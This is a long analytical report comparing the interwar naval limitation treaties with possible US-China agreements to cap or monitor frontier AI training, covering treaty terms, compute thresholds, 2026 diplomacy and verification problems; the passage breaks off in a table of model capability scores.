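# The conditions behind interwar naval limitation, compared with conditions in AI development

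## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the AI agreements they are compared with

Between 1922 and 1936, the world's leading naval powers limited their largest warships by treaty. The first and most important treaty was the Five-Power Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. Under it, they scrapped working battleships, abandoned others half-built, and started almost no new ones for more than a decade. The system lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

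People who want governments to agree on limits for advanced artificial intelligence often cite the interwar naval treaties as a precedent. Rival states were in an expensive race over a technology that each thought vital to its security, and they ended it by negotiation. Historians and arms-control scholars explain the outcome by the conditions of the time: few states could build such ships, nobody could hide one, and the war of 1914 to 1918 had left governments short of money. AI development in 2026 shares some of these conditions and lacks others. How far the precedent applies depends on which of them led to agreement in 1922, and on exactly what governments would be agreeing to today.

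### Capital ships and the race of 1921

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser. Battleships carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour afloat, while battlecruisers had guns of about the same size but gave up some armour for speed. Admirals measured a navy's strength by its capital ships because they expected no smaller ship to survive against them in a fleet action. For ships built from then on, the 1922 treaty legally defined a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches.

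Three countries were building or ordering battleships and battlecruisers in 1921. The US Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, and fifteen of the sixteen were still unfinished in 1921. The largest of the battleships were to displace about 43,000 tons and carry twelve 16-inch guns. Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. It had two new battleships with 16-inch guns and was building several bigger ships. Britain had the largest fleet in the world, but most of it dated from before or during the First World War. To keep up, the Admiralty ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each in October 1921.

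The American government invited the other powers to Washington, and the conference opened on 12 November 1921 with Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, in the chair. Hughes used his opening speech, usually a ceremonial occasion at such meetings, to list the ships he wanted each of the three main navies to give up, many of them by name. The United States would scrap 30 capital ships, fifteen new and fifteen old, totalling 845,740 tons. Britain would drop its four new battlecruisers and scrap 19 older ships, totalling 583,375 tons. Japan would scrap 17 finished and unfinished ships, totalling 448,928 tons, and abandon eight more that existed only as plans. Hughes proposed basing what each navy kept on its existing strength, including ships under construction, and that nobody lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

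### The terms of the Five-Power Treaty

Most of Hughes's proposal survived the bargaining. The hardest case was the *Mutsu*, a ship that Hughes had listed as unfinished but Japan maintained was complete. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship instead. In exchange, the United States finished two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain could build two new ones. The totals Hughes had suggested, 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, rose slightly to accommodate these changes.

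| Power | Capital-ship total under Article IV (tons) | Ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 22 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 10 | 221,170 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | 182,800 |

The Article IV totals give the treaty's best-known ratio, 5 to 5 to 3, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each. The fleets would reach these replacement totals gradually as old ships wore out, so Britain and France could begin above them. In the meantime, the treaty listed the individual ships each navy could keep.

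No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons (Article V) or carry a gun of more than 16 inches (Article VI). All the large designs of 1921 exceeded the tonnage limit. Navies had been weighing ships in several ways, so the limit required a common measure. The treaty defined standard displacement as the weight of the complete ship, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. A ton was 2,240 pounds.

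The building holiday ran for ten years from Hughes's speech, until November 1931. During that time no party could lay the keel of a capital ship, apart from the two British vessels and a small allowance for France and Italy, whose fleets were older. After that, the parties could replace a ship only when it was twenty years old, on a timetable set out in the treaty. Each government also had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement, when it laid the keel, and what the ship's displacement and main dimensions would be.

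The powers had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the ships on the scrapping lists incapable of fighting, and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. They could sink a ship permanently or break it up, and each navy could keep one as a target. Each power could also convert two of its condemned ships into aircraft carriers, which had their own limits on total tonnage. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit their number. It also froze fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific, barred private yards from building oversized warships for countries outside the treaty, and restricted the fitting of merchant ships for guns.

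The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it on that date by giving two years' notice. If none did, it would continue until two years after one of them gave notice. One power's withdrawal ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet in conference within a year.

In June 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships, but the talks ended in August without a treaty because the Americans and the British could not agree about cruisers. On 22 April 1930, in London, the same three governments agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also agreed to scrap or disarm nine more capital ships between them and to extend the building holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy accepted only some of the terms. Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, and on 29 December 1934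 it gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty on 25 March 1936, without Italy and without Japan, whose delegates had walked out in January. The Washington limits expired on 31 December 1936.

The 1936 treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage and the ratios between navies. It kept the cap of 35,000 tons on each ship and limited guns to 14 inches, which would revert to 16 inches if Japan or Italy stayed outside the treaty. With the ratios gone, the signatories were largely promising not to surprise each other. Each agreed to disclose its building programme in the first four months of the year, and the particulars of every ship at least four months before laying its keel.

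### What an AI agreement would have to count

A present-day AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights through a training run, in which software passes huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly each time. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. The model differs most from a battleship in that the file can be copied for almost nothing.

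A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. The term is relative to other current models, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

Compute is the computation that goes into training or running a model, and also the chips that supply it. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations. For the common type of language model, training takes roughly

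compute ≈ 6 × (parameters in use) × (tokens of training data),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Its training needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would need about ten weeks. The example is invented, but the scale is one that legislators have already written into law: the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations.

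Compute could serve in an AI agreement somewhat as tonnage did in 1922, as a measurable proxy for a danger that people can't measure directly. The proxy is imperfect, partly because better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same amount of compute produces a stronger model each year. The formula also covers only the main stage of training, and an agreement that ignored the later stages would miss much of what makes a current model capable.

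### Two agreements to test

"An AI treaty" could mean many different agreements, and a condition that one needs may be irrelevant to another. This report uses two of them as test cases throughout.

A ceiling agreement forbids AI training or capability above a stated level. Its naval counterparts are Articles IV to VI. Negotiators could set the level in compute, for example no training run above 10^27 operations, so that a developer would know before starting whether a run was legal. They could also set it in capability, for example no system that can design its own successor without human help. A capability limit is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to apply in time. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, warned at a forum in Hong Kong that even the leading developers may be unable to tell beforehand that a model is about to overstep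 its limits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The same article describes an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, who wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. His proposal limits the pace of change, but it still counts as a ceiling because it would make some development illegal even if a company did it openly.

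A warning agreement obliges the parties to declare large training runs and let them be monitored, but it does not limit capability. A government could permit a run of any size as long as the other side knew of it. The closest naval equivalent is the exchange of building programmes in the 1936 treaty, though that exchange was not monitored. A warning agreement gives the parties time to respond, since a state that learns of a rival's run before it ends can ask questions, prepare its defences or start a run of its own.

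Under a ceiling, a government gives up systems it could have had, and it must believe that its rivals are doing the same. Under a warning agreement, it gives up secrecy. A state would violate a ceiling by training too strong a model, even openly, and a warning agreement by training in secret, even if the model turned out to be mediocre.

### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

Governments have signed at least one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and doesn't limit AI training. Relations between the United States and China matter most for the comparison with 1922, and the two governments took a first step in September 2026.

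China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue between the two countries took place at that month's trade consultations in the United States, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired it. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the standing dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and said it would meet again "in November 2026".

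In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that he wanted a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

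It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), but their meeting was not a session of the dialogue. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next, still gave the next exchange as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news item, is the most specific report. It said both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November, and were preparing it within their trade talks. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a session. In December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and added that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up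 meeting at APEC. The officials may have met quietly, but no result has become public.

The Shenzhen summit produced a statement about military AI, though the two governments describe it differently. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general, with Xi asking both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military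 systems. It also cites a narrower understanding from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how it would apply the new pledge or monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even as Bessent describes it, the pledge concerns how armed forces use AI and would not restrict the training of AI models.

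The two governments therefore have no agreement resembling a ceiling, and influential people on both sides have spoken against that kind of restraint. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

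The incident channel is at most part of a warning agreement. It would be used to report incidents that had already happened, whereas a warning agreement would require a declaration before a large training run began and monitoring after that. The channel's terms also still need to be defined. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, urged the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. The navies of 1922 similarly had to agree on what counted as a ton.

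## How to tell whether a missing condition is decisive

AI development in 2026 lacks several conditions that were present when governments agreed to limit their navies in 1922. That alone does not rule out an AI agreement. A condition can be present when governments sign a treaty without having helped bring the treaty about, and even if it did help, something else might have served in its place.

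### Present, helpful, necessary or replaceable

All five signatories of the 1922 treaty had fought on the same side in the First World War, but someone would still have to show that this made a difference. Other conditions, such as American code-breaking, clearly helped. During the Washington conference, code-breakers read Tokyo's cables and confirmed how low a ratio Japan would accept, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. But the United States could manage without this help. Secretary of State Henry Stimson stopped the code-breaking in 1929, and the Americans still got a treaty in London the next year, though the British were by then reading both delegations' messages.

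A condition is necessary if there would have been no agreement without it. People often call a condition necessary when something else could replace it, as the Japanese navy did in 1921. Its leaders cabled that a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one was "absolutely mandatory" (quoted in Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, 2022). Japan then accepted 60 per cent, partly because the same admirals thought they would lose a shipbuilding race if the talks collapsed, and partly because the United States and Britain agreed to freeze their fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The admirals had wanted 70 per cent so that they could win a battle in their own waters, and the freeze gave them much of the same advantage, because an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker by the time it got there.

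### The decisive-gap test

A missing condition is a decisive gap if an agreement cannot do without its function and no workable substitute exists. For each condition that AI lacks, the test is what function it served in the naval case and whether anything else could serve that function for AI. A substitute is workable if the parties would accept it and it would act fast enough to matter.

The jobs fall into three groups.

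| Job | Conditions that did it in 1922 | What goes wrong if nothing does it |
|---|---|---|
| Making governments want a deal | Tight budgets, an expected American win in any race, public pressure after the war, no civilian market to give up | Governments refuse to sign, or sign and later leave |
| Letting them check it | Ships that were large, slow to build and hard to hide | Each side suspects the others of cheating and cannot find out |
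| Letting them carry it out | Few states able to build, government control over shipbuilders, few makers of armour and heavy guns | Governments sign, but somebody carries on building |

Some conditions belong in more than one row. With few capable states, for example, each government also had fewer rivals to watch.

An agreement needs all three jobs done, but it usually doesn't depend on any particular condition, because several conditions can do the same job. For example, a government may want to stop building because it is short of money or because it is afraid of what it is building. If AI developers have plenty of money, the lack of budget pressure is decisive only if fear and every other motive are also too weak.

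A missing condition can be decisive for one of the two test agreements but not the other. Governments give up more under a ceiling than under a warning agreement, so they need a stronger motive to accept one. To check compliance, they have to measure a rival's runs or models under a ceiling, and find undeclared runs under a warning agreement.

### Four naval conferences compared

The naval powers negotiated four times between 1921 and 1936, with different results. The entries below on spending and on leaders' commitment follow Dingman's account.

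| Conference | Large warships hard to hide? | Governments' view of naval spending | Commitment of national leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Yes | Cut it | High | Treaty |
| Geneva, 1927 | Yes | Cut it | Low | No treaty |
| London, 1930 | Yes | Cut it, urgently after the 1929 crash | High | Treaty |
| London, 1935–36 | Yes | Increase it to revive the economy | Low | Japan left, and the others dropped the ratios |

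At Geneva the three leading naval powers provisionally agreed on destroyers and submarines, according to the delegates' joint statement, printed in the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 1 to September 1* (1927). The talks failed over cruisers. The American delegates proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and the British Empire, with each navy free to build whatever types the Washington treaty allowed. The British wanted a strict limit on the number of large cruisers with 8-inch guns, and a separate class of smaller ones with 6-inch guns that they could afford to build in large numbers. The Admiralty's minimum was 70 cruisers.

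These positions came from different ideas of what cruisers were for. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, traces the dispute to the law of blockade. Britain wanted light cruisers to patrol its trade routes in peacetime and to stop neutral ships from trading with its enemies in war. The United States expected to be one of those neutrals and wanted heavy cruisers that could get through a British blockade. Most British ministers thought a breakdown would do less harm than accepting the American terms. Neither government had shown the other its plan beforehand. William Shearer, a lobbyist paid by American shipbuilders, also worked against a deal. Historians still disagree about which side was more to blame.

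The Geneva conference failed despite a small number of parties, ships that were easy to see and a wish to save money, so these conditions were not sufficient for an agreement. Fear of American shipyards did not make them sufficient either. Dingman reports that on the eve of the talks, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with a naval race backed by America's "unlimited wealth".

The crash of October 1929 was not necessary for the main Anglo-American bargain in London in 1930, because Britain had made its main concession before the crash. At Geneva in 1927 the British had asked for about 450,000 tons of cruisers, according to Hoover's *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930). A newspaper report of 18 September 1929, *Naval Armament* (National Library of New Zealand), gave Britain's final requirement as 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, against an American proposal of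 315,000. The treaty allowed Britain exactly that tonnage. Dingman writes that after the crash, limiting navies looked like the easiest way for governments to cut spending, so the crash may have helped them to finish the bargain and defend it at home.

By then, Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government had also taken office in Britain, in June 1929, and both sides had prepared. Hoover said he had studied the Geneva failure and decided that "adequate preparation and preliminary negotiation" could deal with its causes. According to a November 1929 report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, Charles Dawes, Hoover's ambassador in London, believed there would have been no agreement if naval experts and politicians had argued over the technical questions together in public. The negotiators also found a substitute for the cruiser ratio that Japan wanted. Japan would eventually have only about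 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so Japan would still have about 72 per cent in 1935.

By the time the delegates met again in December 1935, Japan had invaded Manchuria, left the League of Nations and demanded equality with the other two navies. Warships were as easy to see as before, but Japan's anti-treaty admirals had won control of naval policy, and politicians who had once expected smaller budgets to bring prosperity now expected it from larger ones, even for ships. Dingman adds that years of bargaining had turned fleet ratios into a measure of national status, which made a 60 per cent ratio harder for Japan to accept. American and British leaders thought they would win a naval race and had other plans ready if the talks failed. Being able to check the treaty and carry it out easily was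 not enough to preserve it once a major party no longer wanted it.

### What four conferences cannot show

A single failure with a condition in place shows that the condition was not sufficient, and a single success without it shows that it was not necessary. The naval record is better evidence about sufficiency than about necessity. Large ships were visible at the time of all four conferences, so visibility cannot explain why two succeeded and two did not. The conferences also cannot show whether a treaty would have been possible without visibility. The same governments' failure to limit armies and air forces is a closer test, but armies and aircraft differed from battleships in many ways besides visibility.

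The commitment of national leaders matches the results in all four cases. But leaders may stake their reputations on a conference because they already expect it to succeed. In that case, their commitment is a sign that governments want a deal rather than a separate cause of one.

There are also far too few cases to settle such questions by counting. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations, but there were only four conferences. Nor were the conferences independent, since the negotiators of 1930 had studied the 1927 conference. The decisive-gap test is therefore based on the job each condition did for the people making the decision, which cabinet papers and cables can show even when there is no other case to compare.

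### Does arms control only ratify earlier decisions?

Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that treaties generally endorse limits that governments have already chosen for themselves. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Before the Washington conference, Britain, the United States and Japan had each turned against large naval programmes for reasons of their own.
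2. The treaty's limits were in line with those decisions.
3. The treaty therefore recorded their restraint and did not cause it.
4. Later treaties fit the same pattern.
5. So where governments have little appetite for limits, negotiation generally cannot create it.

Good evidence supports the opening premise. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Congress wanted to balance the budget and satisfy the peace movement. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, admitted the country could not afford his "eight-eight" fleet. Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, takes a similar view in a 1991 article, calling the treaties "merely a symptom". He points out that Congress had rejected a second large building programme in 1919 and slowed the one it had approved in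 1916. Costlow's later case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, between the United States and the Soviet Union. By his account, President Reagan's approach hardly changed between 1983 and 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power made the difference.

The best reply is that the governments of 1921 were willing to stop building if the others did, but had not decided to stop regardless. Britain ordered its new battlecruisers two years after it told its armed forces to expect no great war, and the American programme was still under way. Katō said he wanted to scrap his programme "when given a chance", and the American invitation gave him one. Perhaps Congress would have denied the American ships enough money anyway, as Hoffman believes, but Britain and Japan could not count on it. When each government's restraint depends on the others', an agreement not only records their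 decision to stop but also lets them act on it.

Events after Geneva also count against a simple version of Costlow's view. Szudarek recounts that in November 1927 the British cabinet decided to build only one of the three cruisers planned for that year, though no treaty required the cut. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had pressed for it and had rejected the Admiralty's claim that Britain needed 70 cruisers, yet he was among the strongest opponents of promising the Americans equality by treaty. A government can therefore want fewer ships without wanting a treaty. A month after the British decision, the chairman of the House naval committee in Washington proposed 71 new warships costing $740 million. Britain's restraint alone had not persuaded American supporters of a big navy to hold back.

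The London treaty fits Costlow's account better, because Britain lowered its demands after a change of government. The treaty also left the United States plenty of room to build. Coolidge (1930), in *Calvin Coolidge Says, July 22, 1930*, regretted that the powers had not secured a "real reduction". Figures from Hoover (1930), in *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty*, support his complaint for the American side. In battleships, carriers and cruisers, the American fleet would grow by 102,000 tons by 1937, while the British fleet would shrink by 140,000.

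Costlow is right that some willingness has to exist before talks can succeed. But in the AI case, the absence of cuts at home is weak evidence that willingness is missing. A government that would stop only if its rival stopped will, until then, build just as fast as one that does not want to stop at all. Conditional offers and outright refusals are better evidence of whether a government is willing. Trump's statement to the APEC leaders is an outright refusal, which is evidence against even conditional willingness for now.

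### Do formal limits favour the party willing to leave?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports AI talks with China but opposes binding limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which it published in 2026 ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi, can be set out like this:

1. The members of a treaty plan their forces around its limits.
2. One member can leave and build freely while its former partners remain constrained, as Japan did from 1934.
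3. A member can also stay and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.
4. AI makes both dangers worse, because compliant research looks the same as research that breaks the rules, and AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.
5. Binding limits would therefore hurt whichever country honoured them.

The claim about Japan is legally wrong. As Hoffman points out, Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934 and laid down the *Yamato*, the first of its giant battleships, in 1937, when the treaties no longer applied. Under the Washington treaty, one power's withdrawal also released all the others. The later treaties had escape clauses too. Article 21 of the 1930 London treaty (in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand) let a party exceed its tonnage limit if it judged that shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty affected its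 security. The 1936 treaty had a similar clause for light surface ships.

Hoffman also argues that the limits constrained Japan more than they constrained the United States. By 1936 Japan had built up to its limit on aircraft carriers, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised fewer ships than the treaties permitted, and by 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. Hoffman was arguing for naval arms control with the Soviet Union, but these figures do not depend on that argument.

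A better version of R Street's argument is that a treaty can restrain a country more through the political expectations it creates than through its terms. Costlow cites historians who found that Congress hesitated to pay for new ships because a later treaty might scrap them, and that the British Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers while politicians hoped for further cuts. Hoffman answers that pacifism and thrift would have kept the American and British fleets small anyway, and the evidence does not let us separate the two explanations.

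The risk from a country leaving an agreement depends on how quickly the others can respond. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. A frontier developer that already had the chips could start a previously forbidden training run as soon as its government left a ceiling agreement, and finish it within months. R Street's worry is in this respect more serious for AI than for battleships. A long notice period would help only if the departing government respected it. Withdrawal from a warning agreement is less of a risk, because the others never stopped training and the country that left would gain only secrecy.

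The naval powers used tonnage because they could all count it and were willing to bargain over it, even though it measured fighting power poorly. In 1930 Hoover told the Senate that American naval experts could not agree whether 30,000 tons of cruisers with 8-inch guns were worth more than 38,000 tons with 6-inch guns. A year earlier, the British and American governments had planned to settle such differences with an agreed "yardstick", according to diplomatic telegrams published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* explains that the US Navy's General Board denied that equal fleets would mean equal sea power, because Britain had more bases and far more merchant ships. In the AI case, R Street Institute objects that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its capability. That objection is fair, but an AI agreement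 would more likely measure compute.

Compute could serve the same purpose, though it is also an imperfect measure. The other half of R Street's premise, that compliance and violation look alike, is harder to answer, because even a good unit of measurement doesn't help a government that cannot find out how many units its rival has used.

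## How many parties have to agree

Only a handful of countries could build a capital ship in 1921, and five of them signed the treaty. AI development appears to involve more actors. Whether it involves too many for any agreement to hold, a common objection to the naval comparison, depends on which of them would have to sign. Even in 1922, three of the five signatories took on most of the obligations.

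### Three main parties and two lesser ones

The United States, Britain and Japan were the countries in the naval race in 1921, and the treaty required the most from them. Article II requires only those three to dispose of every capital ship not on their lists of ships to keep, and Article XIX freezes bases and fortifications only in their Pacific territories (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). The three agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023).

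France and Italy had stopped work on their new battleships during the war and could not afford to compete. Hughes left them out of his opening proposal, but leaving them out of the treaty would have been risky, because Britain was accepting a fixed total tonnage and needed its nearest neighbours with battle fleets to accept one too. The terms for France and Italy were easier in some ways. They could lay down new ships in 1927 and 1929, during the building holiday, and divide their tonnage among as many ships as they liked, within the usual limit on each ship's size.

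The number five also reflects how the negotiators grouped the parties. Delegates signed separately for Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India, but these countries shared the British Empire's single total.

### The quarrel between France and Italy

Even five parties were hard to keep in agreement. When the powers exchanged ratifications in August 1923, the French representative declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other classes of ship. But Mussolini's government, which had the same capital-ship total as France under the treaty, wanted equality in every other class as well. The French replied that they also had an Atlantic coast and a large empire to defend, so equal fleets would leave them weaker than Italy in the Mediterranean.

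France and Italy declined to take part in the Geneva conference of 1927. France objected to discussing navies separately from armies and air forces, and preferred to work through the League of Nations. At London in 1930, both countries signed the treaty but stayed outside Part III, which limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 24 of the treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied those limits only to the United States, Britain and Japan until all five countries agreed on terms for France and Italy, which they never did.

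The three main powers went ahead despite the refusal of France and Italy, which Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) judges to have caused less trouble than one might expect. The trouble came later, when the two countries began building new battleships. France laid down the *Dunkerque* in 1932 to answer a new class of German armoured ships. Italy laid down two larger battleships in 1934, and France replied with the *Richelieu* in 1935. By then, in Naval Gazing's view, the powers had no hope of extending the building holiday again.

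### Germany, Soviet Russia and the outsider clauses

Two large countries, Germany and Soviet Russia, did not sign the 1922 naval treaty, but the signatories could tolerate their absence because neither could build a large navy. The Versailles treaty of 1919 limited Germany to six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and banned it from having submarines. Soviet Russia lacked the industry and money for a naval build-up, as the political scientist Robert Farley explains in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*.

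A country that could not build battleships might still have bought them. Before the war, Brazil, Chile and Turkey had ordered battleships from British yards. Article XV prevented this by banning signatories from building oversized warships for non-signatories. Article XVI required each signatory to tell the others about any foreign order, and Article XVIII barred it from giving or selling its warships to another navy.

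The 1922 treaty had no clause that let a party exceed its limits because an outsider was building. Under Article XXI, a government that thought a change of circumstances threatened its security could call a conference, but any amendment needed the agreement of all five parties. The later treaties were more flexible. The escape clause in Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let a party to Part III exceed its limits in response to construction by any power outside Part III, including France and Italy, which had signed the rest of the treaty. A party that used the clause had to tell the other two Part III parties how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and they could then increase their own tonnage in proportion.

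The 1936 treaty went further by letting a party exceed its limits if an outsider authorised or acquired a ship above them, as the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. The party first had to notify the others, and they would all consult for three months to keep the departures small. After that, each was free to act. Britain, France and the United States used this clause in 1938 to raise the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to give assurances about its new ones.

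Outsiders could also join later. In 1935 Britain made a separate agreement with Germany that allowed it a fleet 35 per cent as strong as the British one, if it kept to the Washington and London rules on types of ship. This brought Germany partly into the system, but it also gave up the Versailles limits, which had made Germany's absence from the naval treaties harmless. Germany had stayed weak for a long time for an outsider, since the Washington treaty was by then thirteen years old, but it had already laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before signing.

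### The arithmetic of numbers

With *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair can have a dispute like the one between France and Italy. More parties also mean more chances for somebody to cheat. If each party complies independently with probability *p*, the probability that all comply is *p*ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 0.95, and its last two columns give the lowest and highest possible values of this probability if the decisions are not independent.

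| Parties | Pairs | All comply, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

For twelve parties to be as reliable as three, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.987 instead of 0.95.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because governments often respond to the same events. If a depression or a scandal made the parties either all comply or all cheat, the chance that all comply would stay at 0.95 however many there were. That chance would be lowest if no two parties ever cheated at the same time. The independent figures are much closer to the lowest figures than to 0.95, so for a given *p* they probably understate the chance that every party in a large group complies.

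Governments also respond to one another, which has the opposite effect. Suppose each of twelve parties has a 0.05 chance of cheating unprovoked, and one breach leads all the rest to follow. The agreement still survives with probability 0.54, but each party's chance of complying falls from 0.95 to 0.54 because any of the other eleven can provoke it. An estimate of *p* based on studying each government alone would not account for this drop.

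The calculation also treats every breach as equally serious. An extra Italian battleship would have worried France far more than Japan, whereas an American breach would have ended the treaty in practice. The most important number is how many parties there are whose cheating would make the others abandon an agreement, and in the 1920s it was closer to three than five.

### Three counts for AI

AI has three groups to count: the states that can host frontier training, the frontier developers, and the followers who can reproduce a capability later.

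The United States and China both have developers capable of frontier training and can host it. Other countries can host it without having a frontier developer of their own. In 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates and American partners announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. The number of possible hosts is likely to grow, although most would depend on imported chips. The naval treaty dealt with a similar problem in Article V, which forbade oversized ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. Similar wording in an AI agreement would cover both an American company's training run in Abu Dhabi and a foreign company's run in Texas.

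There are more developers than hosts. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes a race between about five companies, "perhaps just two—at most a dozen", alongside a race between two superpowers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its table of models up to May 2026 includes these:

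| Developer | Country | Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
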